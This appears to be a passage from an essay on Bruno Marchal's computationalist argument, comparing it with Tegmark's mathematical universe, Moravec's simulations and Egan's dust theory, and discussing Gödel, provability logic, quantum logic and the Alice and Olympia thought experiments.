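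Marchal also wrote that he agreed with Tegmark that reality is mathematical, but had "no clue" what "all mathematics" could be. In 2018 he added that an attempt to capture it as the category of all categories had failed. Arithmetic is enough for him because, if Church's thesis is true, it contains every computation, including those of machines that reason about sets and real numbers. His objection to "all mathematics" is a good one against the unrestricted Level IV, but has less force against the computable structures, which Tegmark can define and number. Even so, by the diagonal argument that Marchal used to introduce the dovetailer, no program can list all the structures whose relations always yield an answer without also listing others. Unlike Tegmark, Marchal doesn't have to separate them, because the dovetailer runs everything.

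### The mistake about Gödel

Marchal began his reply with a point of logic about Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency. Tegmark took this to imply that we can never be completely sure that ordinary mathematics is consistent, and that a finite proof of 0 = 1 might exist.

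Arithmetic's inability to prove its own consistency gives no reason to doubt that it is consistent. Such a proof would be worthless as evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. There is a simple argument for consistency from outside the theory. The axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, so no proof can end in 0 = 1. Someone may distrust this argument, but they would need a reason other than Gödel's theorem.

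Marchal also guessed where the confusion came from. If we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's theorem, so some structure satisfies all its axioms. That structure contains an object that meets the formal definition of a proof of 0 = 1. But for each ordinary number, the theory can prove that the object is not that number. The object is an infinite "number" and doesn't correspond to any proof that someone could write down.

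Tegmark kept the disputed passage in the published version. In a footnote, he grants that a proof of consistency inside arithmetic would be worthless, and bases his doubt on the fact that proofs from outside arithmetic use stronger and perhaps more suspect axioms. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how far to trust those axioms, and the theorem does not make a proof of 0 = 1 any more likely.

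### One structure or a border

In *Discussion of the MUH*, Tenneson (2008) tried to start a conversation about Tegmark's hypothesis, and Marchal used it to state his main disagreement. He wrote that the physical world is "more like a sort of border" of mathematics and cannot be one mathematical structure among others.

Tegmark holds that physicists are looking for the structure we inhabit, and that the inhabitants of other structures would find other fundamental equations. Marchal holds that there is no such structure to find. For him, a law of physics is what holds in all the continuations of a machine's state, wherever in arithmetic they occur. Physics therefore depends on all computations at once, and it describes the limits of what a machine can know about its own future. He expects every machine that examines itself to arrive at the same basic laws, whatever its history.

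Tegmark could answer by giving up the identity thesis and keeping most of his theory. He allows that many structures may look the same to their inhabitants, and says this "merely complicates" the measure problem. He also suggests that a structure with an n-bit description might have a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A frog with counterparts in many structures could then use the weights of all of them to work out what to expect. If one simple structure dominated, as one set of laws might among Schmidhuber's programs, Tegmark could go on doing physics as before. He would still have conceded the principle to Marchal, because even that success would depend on a calculation over all the structures, which would make the measure problem the central problem of physics.

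Tegmark didn't give this answer, or any other, in the 2007 discussion. On 7 May he thanked everyone for their comments and said he hoped to respond when his teaching finished, but he did not return to the thread. His essay *Shut up and calculate*, dated September 2007, repeats the argument from external reality and again distinguishes two ways of viewing that reality. The published paper thanks both Marchal and Schmidhuber for helpful comments.

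### What a machine can prove about itself

In his 2004 paper, Marchal replaces the two diaries with definitions from provability logic, the study of what a theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, provability in a fixed theory has a unique and unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Marchal considers a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic and supposes that everything it proves is true. He writes Bp for "the machine proves p" and f for a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

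By Gödel's second theorem, the machine cannot prove ¬Bf, the statement that it never proves a contradiction. The logician Martin Löb showed, more generally, that the machine can prove "if I prove p, then p is true" only for statements p that it proves anyway. So although the machine is correct, it cannot prove that it is.

Marchal then borrows a definition of knowledge as true opinion from Plato's *Theaetetus*. The machine knows p if it proves p and p is true, written Bp & p. Since this machine proves only truths, it knows exactly what it proves, but it cannot prove that Bp and Bp & p are always equivalent. If p is the contradiction f, for example, Bf & f is false because f is false. To prove that Bf is equivalent to Bf & f, the machine would have to prove that Bf is also false. That would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem shows it cannot do.

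In *The 12 systems*, Marchal (2013) separates these facts into two systems. He describes G as a complete account of what the machine can prove about its own provability, and G* as what is true about it. The equivalence of Bp and Bp & p belongs to G* but not to G. Marchal takes Bp as the third-person view, in which the machine reasons about a description of itself, as a patient might discuss a scan of his brain with the doctor. Bp & p is the first-person view. The machine can write Bp & p for any one statement p, but it has no general formula for "I know", because no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. Marchal infers that the knower cannot identify itself with any machine it can describe, and suggests that this may explain why people hesitate to accept a digital brain.

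Tegmark's bird and frog views do not differ in this way. The frog has a limited vantage point, but Tegmark does not define its view by what it can prove. He writes that an infinitely intelligent mathematician could in principle derive even the frog's subjective perceptions from the structure.

A defender of Tegmark can reply that Marchal also takes the bird's view. He assumes from outside that the machine is correct, and can then see the equivalence that the machine can't prove. The gap between G and G* exists for any correct and sufficiently strong theorem-prover, whether or not it has experiences. The definition therefore captures one feature of a first-person view, a limit on self-knowledge, without showing that anyone has that view. Philosophers also commonly object that a lucky guess can be a true opinion without being knowledge. Marchal replies that anyone who rejects the definition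 claims to be able to tell waking from dreaming, which the sixth journey rules out. That doesn't follow, since one can ask for good reasons without demanding an infallible test. But the objection has little force here, because the machine's opinions are proofs rather than guesses.

### The test against quantum logic

Physics, on Marchal's account, should follow from what is certain in all of a machine's continuations. If the traveller will get coffee in both Washington and Moscow, he can be certain of coffee, provided that he arrives somewhere. Without that proviso, a traveller with no continuations could be "certain" of coffee and equally of no coffee. Marchal therefore adds a condition to Bp: the machine bets on p if it proves p and p is consistent with what it proves (Bp & ¬B¬p). A third variant combines the bet with knowledge by also requiring p to be true.

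He restricts p to statements that some number has a property a machine can check, such as "this program halts after n steps for some n". If such a statement is true, a search will eventually find the number and so prove the statement. These statements correspond to the states that the dovetailer reaches.

Marchal compares the resulting logics with quantum logic, which Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann developed from the mathematics of quantum mechanics. In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Quantum logic treats propositions as lines, planes and higher-dimensional spaces through a common point. Let A, B and C be three different lines through that point in a plane. "B or C" is the smallest such space that contains both lines, which is the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is the line A. But A meets each of the other lines only at the common point,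 so "(A and B) or (A and C)" is just that point, and the two expressions are not equivalent.

In 1974 the logician Robert Goldblatt translated a minimal version of quantum logic into a logic of necessity and possibility. One axiom of the latter is that if p is true, then p is necessarily possible. Marchal found that all three of his variants obey this axiom for the restricted statements, once he counts what is true of the machine as well as what it can prove. He then reversed Goldblatt's translation to obtain three "arithmetical quantum logics". He identifies sensations with the truths in the second and third logics that the machine cannot prove, since a person cannot fully communicate sensations either.

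Marchal nicknamed the axiom the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation", but it contains no time, energy or numerical probabilities. His logics' agreement with minimal quantum logic also cannot show that a world is quantum rather than classical, because everything that minimal quantum logic proves is valid in ordinary logic too. To show that, his logics must also break some ordinary laws in the way that quantum mechanics does. In 2004 he wrote that he did not yet know whether the result was good or bad news for comp. He left open whether his logics obey the stronger laws of physicists' quantum logic, whether they violate Bell's inequalities, and whether one can define a quantum computer in them.

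The physicist John Bell's inequalities follow from a simple kind of reasoning. If A and B are both true, then either A and C are true or B and not-C are true, because C is either true or false. Measurements on entangled particles violate the inequalities. Marchal has to translate the formula about A, B and C into his logics and check whether they prove it. His logics are decidable, so a finite calculation would give the answer.

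Nobody has completed that calculation. In 2008 Marchal told the list that Eric Vandenbussche had solved the first open problem of his thesis but that "a lot remains". He described his own result as a reason why computationalists must derive physics from arithmetic, not as the derivation itself. *The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics* (Marchal 2015) explains Vandenbussche's solution, but its abstract still ends with "a series of open problems". In 2019 Marchal expected his logics to violate Bell's inequality, but the translated formula was too complex for his theorem-proving program. He thought this "not a bad sign", arguing that only a quantum computer should be able to handle such formulas efficiently. But many formulas with no connection to physics are also hard to check, so the difficulty is not evidence for comp. Marchal also has three logics to choose from, so he could blame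 a failure on choosing the wrong one. In 2004, however, he called the betting variant the literal translation of his argument, so if that variant obeys Bell's inequality, the result should count against him.

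## Moravec's simulations and Egan's dust

Schmidhuber and Tegmark describe everything that exists and then look for the observer in it. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), Moravec instead begins with one computer and asks what makes its activity a simulation of a mind. He concludes that this depends on interpretation, and that any process can be interpreted as simulating any world.

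### From a weather map to a rock

A weather simulation is a long series of numbers, which a second program translates into pictures of clouds. Engineers keep the translation simple because they have to run it. A simulated world containing a simulated person doesn't need a translation, because he has his experiences whether or not anyone outside can read the numbers. He wouldn't notice if the computer stopped and restarted, or stored its data in Roman numerals.

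Moravec (1999) illustrates this with a story in *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, a post to the Everything List. An experimenter builds a computer that holds a mind and its virtual surroundings, and a box that lets him talk to the mind. He dies on the way home, and nothing remains of the box. The computer keeps running, but nobody suspects it contains a mind. Later someone finds his notes and rebuilds the box, and the mind describes at length what it has been doing. Moravec infers that the mind never lacked an observer, because it was observing itself.

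For Moravec, an interpretation is a mapping from the states of a process to views of a world. The mapping can be a short program or a huge table that lists a view for each state. With the right table, the ticks of a clock can represent the successive moments of any history, and the jostling of atoms in a rock can represent the thoughts of a mind. The table already contains the whole history, so the clock is unnecessary. Moravec then asks in what sense the simulated world exists without a machine or an outside interpreter. He answers, following Plato, that the abstract relations that make up a mind exist in their own right, as numbers do, and that a robot, a book or a brain is "just a way of peeking at them".

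Moravec rejects the obvious response, which is to disallow tables that are too long. He argues that there is no natural cut-off, and that a foreign language also sounds like gibberish until someone learns it. This works against anyone who would allow only what people can decode today, but it is weaker against someone who asks what the process contributes, because the rock supplies only a series of distinct moments and the table supplies everything else.

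### If the suffering exists anyway

Moravec sees that his view seems to make cruelty harmless. If a simulation only lets us observe a mind that exists regardless, then hurting a person adds no more suffering to reality than a cruel move in a video game. He answers that choices still matter to the person who makes them, because each choice selects the world that person must then live in, and the effects of physical acts spread irreversibly. He also accepts that, on his view, someone who runs a sealed simulation full of people in agony is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist who writes unhappy characters, unless the simulation warps its viewers or the tortured minds escape into our networks.

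This answer leaves out the victim, but Moravec could have included him. If my choices matter to my own future, even though other versions of me live through the alternatives, they matter in the same way to the man I am about to hit, who will share the world I select. The same is true of a simulated person if what I do to the computer affects what he should expect next. Whether it does depends on the weights of his possible continuations, and Moravec gives no rule for calculating those.

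### Durham's ten seconds

In *Permutation City*, Egan (1994) reaches a similar view through an experiment. In June 2045, Paul Durham wakes up as a Copy, a computer model of his own brain and body, in a virtual flat in Sydney. Four earlier Copies shut themselves down within fifteen minutes of their own time, so the original Durham has disabled that option. The Copy eventually agrees to collaborate. In one trial, the computer jumps ten seconds ahead in the Copy's life and then works backwards through the states in between.

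The Copy notices nothing odd, because his state at the tenth second includes memories of the first nine and his state at the third includes memories of only two, whichever the computer produces first. He cannot detect the order in which his states are produced, just as Marchal's travellers cannot detect a delay. Durham then asks why anything should have to put the states in order. In his dust theory, the universe is at bottom a cloud of unconnected events, without space or time. If the states of his mind occur somewhere in the cloud, however scattered, he will experience them in sequence.

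In *The Dust Theory*, a web page he started in 2007, Egan answers readers' questions about the novel and admits that the jump would "almost certainly" be impossible. A computer can't find the Copy's state at the tenth second without calculating thousands of earlier states, including the thoughts he will then remember. A reviewer makes the same objection in *Dust*. Egan suggests a version that would work, in which the computer first calculates the intermediate states in some obscure code, then produces them again in reverse order in the usual code. But the first pass is an ordinary computation in the ordinary order, so a sceptic can say that the Copy experienced his ten seconds then and that the backward pass was only a replay.

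Egan also agrees that the experiments prove nothing. The Copy's initial state determines his final state, and so anything he says afterwards, however the computer gets from one to the other. The theory therefore has to be judged on its reasoning, and Egan has yet to hear a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds. Some object that one conscious state must cause the next. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causality is only correlation between states.

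Observers could persist in surroundings far less regular than ours. Egan argues that if every arrangement of the dust that contains observers is real, those with chaos around the observers outnumber those with uniform laws by billions to one. He therefore takes our orderly universe as strong evidence against the "pure" theory. He suspects that some further principle is at work but has never managed to make it precise.

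A later correction shows that a mind in the dust could know little about its past. Durham plans to start a simulated universe in a state that its own rules could never have produced from an earlier one. He thinks that anyone who traced their history back to that state would have found the only history that could account for their experience. In 2009 the mathematician Yair Glasner told Egan about a theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill. In a simulation of this kind, states without a predecessor exist only if some other states have more than one possible predecessor. Someone tracing their history backwards could therefore reach a state with more than one possible past, so Durham's proof fails.

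Egan calls Moravec's ideas "essentially identical" to the dust theory but draws a different lesson from them. He now thinks that anyone who let intelligent life evolve inside a computer, as people do in the novel, would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of creatures would suffer along the way. This objection depends on whether running the program makes a difference to the creatures, and under the pure dust theory it doesn't.

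### The film of Alice's dream

At the seventh step, Marchal's argument still needs a physical computer to run the dovetailer, so a critic can avoid the conclusion by denying that the universe contains one. Marchal tries to answer this objection in the eighth step by arguing against physical supervenience, the thesis that what a person experiences depends only on the physical activity in the brain or computer at the time.

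In *MGA 2*, Marchal (2008) explains the step to the list through a story about Alice, whose artificial brain consists of logic gates. She is asleep, so inputs and outputs can be ignored, and she dreams that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. Engineers flatten her circuit between two sheets of glass and replace its wires with laser beams. Comp permits this because only the computation matters. The engineers save the circuit's state at the start of the dream, then film the circuit as it runs the dream.

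When some gates break, the engineers restart the dream and project the film onto the glass, so that light arrives wherever a broken gate should have sent it. The working gates behave exactly as before, so a believer in physical supervenience should say that Alice is still dreaming. But the film can stand in for any number of broken gates. If all of them break, only a film projected onto broken gates remains. Marchal thinks no one can believe that this projection is conscious, because a film computes nothing.

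Some members of the list could believe that the film would be conscious. Brent Meeker said it would be, with a meaning derived from Alice's earlier life. Kory Heath proposed a simpler case, a grid of cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life and contains creatures complex enough to be conscious. A computer stores a complete run and plays it back by copying the recording rather than applying the rules. Heath found it hard to call the playback conscious, but he didn't know what to say about a creature with half its brain cells following the rules and half coming from the recording. Stathis Papaioannou asked what contradiction would follow from counting the recording as conscious.

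The philosopher Maudlin (1989) had made a similar argument in *Computation and Consciousness*. He imagines a computer that works by filling and emptying water troughs, and supposes that one run on one input produces an experience. He records which trough the machine visits at each step and what it does there. He then lines up troughs in the order of the visits, with pipes between those that stand for the same original trough. An arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying the troughs, will reproduce every change in the run. Maudlin calls this second machine Olympia.

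Olympia can deal with only one input, so a computationalist will say that she isn't running the program. Maudlin therefore attaches a further machine to each trough, which takes over if the trough is not in the expected state. Olympia now responds correctly to any input, but none of the extra machines moves during the original run. Jamming them with a block of wood would not affect that run, but Olympia could no longer handle other inputs, so she would no longer be running the program. Experience therefore cannot depend on the program if it depends only on physical activity. In Marchal's formulation, any experience can accompany arbitrarily little physical activity, or none, even in a system that would have handled every other input correctly.

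### Giving up comp or giving up matter

In the discussion that Prince began in 2015, Papaioannou said that anyone who accepts these arguments has to drop either comp or the need for a physical universe to run the computations. He said most people who accept them drop comp, because they find it absurd that a mind could exist without a physical process. Marchal instead drops the physical universe. Neither the Alice argument nor the Olympia argument gives a reason to prefer his choice, and someone who is surer of matter than of digital survival can reasonably treat the eighth step as a refutation of comp.

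There are also ways to avoid the choice. In a 1999 discussion of Maudlin, Hal Finney suggested that jamming the extra machines might produce a different computation that is also conscious. But a participant in that discussion remarked that Olympia is not far from a rock whose states someone has defined as the run of a mind. Anyone who saves physical supervenience by calling Olympia or the film conscious is close to accepting Moravec's position.

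A physicalist can instead let experience depend on a machine's idle parts as well as its moving ones. A fire alarm that never rings still differs physically from an empty box in what it would do in a fire. In 1999 Marchal called it "rather magical" for an inert block to play such a role. He argued that anyone who ties consciousness to everything a machine could have done has abandoned physical supervenience. That is true by his definition, but what a machine would do is still a physical fact about it. The eighth step therefore refutes only the narrow thesis that experience depends on physical activity alone, and doesn't show that the computer is dispensable.

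Standish found another gap. If every quantum possibility occurs in some branch of a multiverse, the extra machines do move in most branches, and the block of wood changes what happens there. Standish concludes in the abstract of his 2016 paper that comp and materialism clash only in a single, classical universe. He then uses a different argument to reach Marchal's conclusion that matter has no influence on what we observe.

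In March 2008, in Tenneson's discussion of Tegmark, Marchal credited Standish with having found a real problem in the movie-graph argument years before. He called the issue conceptually difficult and said he was "not yet entirely satisfied" with his own reasoning. In 1999, however, he had written that Ockham's razor makes the movie-graph argument unnecessary. If arithmetic already contains every computation, a physical computer is an extra assumption. This favors his view only for someone who already grants that a computation in arithmetic is enough for experience. Prince did not grant this. He said he had always had problems with the last step, and found it unsatisfying without a good argument that the Platonic realm exists.

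### A list and a rule

If the eighth step succeeds, Marchal, Moravec and the dust theorist all hold that minds need no physical machine, but they differ over what a mind does need. Different programs can produce the list 1, 2, 4, 8. One doubles a number at each step and continues with 16. Another calculates the largest number of pieces one can get from a cake with 0, 1, 2 and 3 straight cuts, and continues with 15. The doubling program also determines that 6 would have followed 3, although 3 never comes up.

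Dust and rocks provide only a list of states, and Marchal also requires the rule that connects them. Someone can pair four moments in the history of a rock with 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the pairing doesn't determine what would have followed a 3. In a 2009 exchange about Maudlin, Marchal wrote that a description may contain all the right information and still be "just not a computation at all", because it lacks the logical relation between the steps.

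He had defended the same distinction in May 2005 against Lee Corbin, who compared the dovetailer to the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary collection of all possible books. Corbin doubted that the inhabitants of a timeless mathematical world really compute later states from earlier ones, since one can always make it look as though they do. Marchal answered that the dovetailer executes all programs as well as generating them, and so relates their states to one another. He told Corbin not to reduce all of computer science to the Library. His answer is fair, provided that "executes" does not mean that one state produces the next in time. Arithmetic contains no such process, only the timeless fact that a given program leads from one state to another.

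Moravec illustrates his own view with the same library, which holds every interesting story but adds no information of its own. On 27 July 1999 Marchal agreed with Moravec that deterministic machines can have free will. But he compared a computer that could not have handled other inputs to a doll, a teddy bear or a sculpture, and added: "Unlike Hans I don't understand what would it mean to ascribe them consciousness."

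The disagreement is narrower than this suggests. Moravec also puts the mind in abstract relations, and these can include responses to inputs that never arrive. On the same day, Finney described one of Moravec's examples, a gigantic table that contains a reply for every possible conversation of up to a hundred years. Moravec holds that the table is as conscious as the program that generated it. The table does handle other inputs, so the comparison with a teddy bear applies only to the clock, the rock and the film.

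Marchal said much less about Egan. In a July 2002 message quoted in *Egan's "All Topologies Model"* (May, 2002), he wrote that he had "read and appreciate" *Permutation City*. He did not comment there on the dust theory, so the contrast with it is inferred from his argument.

### Whether a rule brings order

Egan doubted the dust theory because it implies that chaotic surroundings should vastly outnumber lawful ones. Marchal's requirement doesn't remove the chaos, even though a program has to follow its rule while dust can form any sequence of states. The dovetailer runs every program on every input, and most of the possible inputs to a person's program are noise, as Marchal found when he counted a brain's possible next states. Each noisy history is a genuine computation, because the program would have responded differently to different data. The requirement therefore excludes accidental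 minds in rocks and dust, but it leaves plenty of real ones "surrounded by chaotic events", which is what troubled Egan.

His argument relies on counting arrangements, which gives each the same weight. To avoid its conclusion, Marchal needs unequal weights, and the difference between a list and a rule does not supply them. In the same 2005 post, Marchal said that he assigns no measure to strings of any kind. The distinction does make the problem better defined, because one can list all programs and their finite inputs and then ask how to weight them, whereas a cloud of dust that supports every interpretation contains no definite number of minds.

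Moravec comes closer to an answer. He notes that in daily life we meet the number 5 more often than 53783425456, because fewer digits have to match. He thinks we are likewise most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that can produce our minds, and that our consciousness continues most simply if physical laws stay as they were. (After death the simplest continuation may need different laws, and he declines to guess what they are.) This is Schmidhuber's preference for short programs without the formula, and it would answer Egan if it were right. But it also undermines the equal treatment of all interpretations. If simplicity counts, the length of the table should count too. A mind in a rock needs a table as long as its whole life, so it gets almost no weight. This restores the distinction between brains and rocks that Moravec rejected, though as a matter of degree.

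The computer scientist Jason Resch, who took part in the 2008 discussion of Alice, now defends a view of this kind, described in Closer to Truth's *Resch's Platonic Functionalism*. Resch argues that an emulation of a brain would be conscious exactly as the brain is. He also holds that mathematical objects exist and include every computation, among them one that reproduces the history of our universe down to each particle interaction. The people in that computation write books about consciousness just as we do. If they are as conscious as we are, we cannot rule out that we are them, and Resch uses Ockham's razor to discard the separate physical world.

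This resembles Marchal's 1999 fallback and does not depend on the film. Resch sided with those who denied that a recording is conscious. He was also struck that our universe, seen as a four-dimensional whole, looks like a recording, and he thought this might support Marchal.

According to Closer to Truth, Resch holds that "computational consistency" makes the typical observer's experience lawful. But a program that receives noise follows its rule as consistently as one that receives orderly input, so consistency does not provide the measure needed to say which observers are typical. Resch also says Marchal has shown that comp predicts quantum logic and non-locality, which overstates what Marchal has derived so far.
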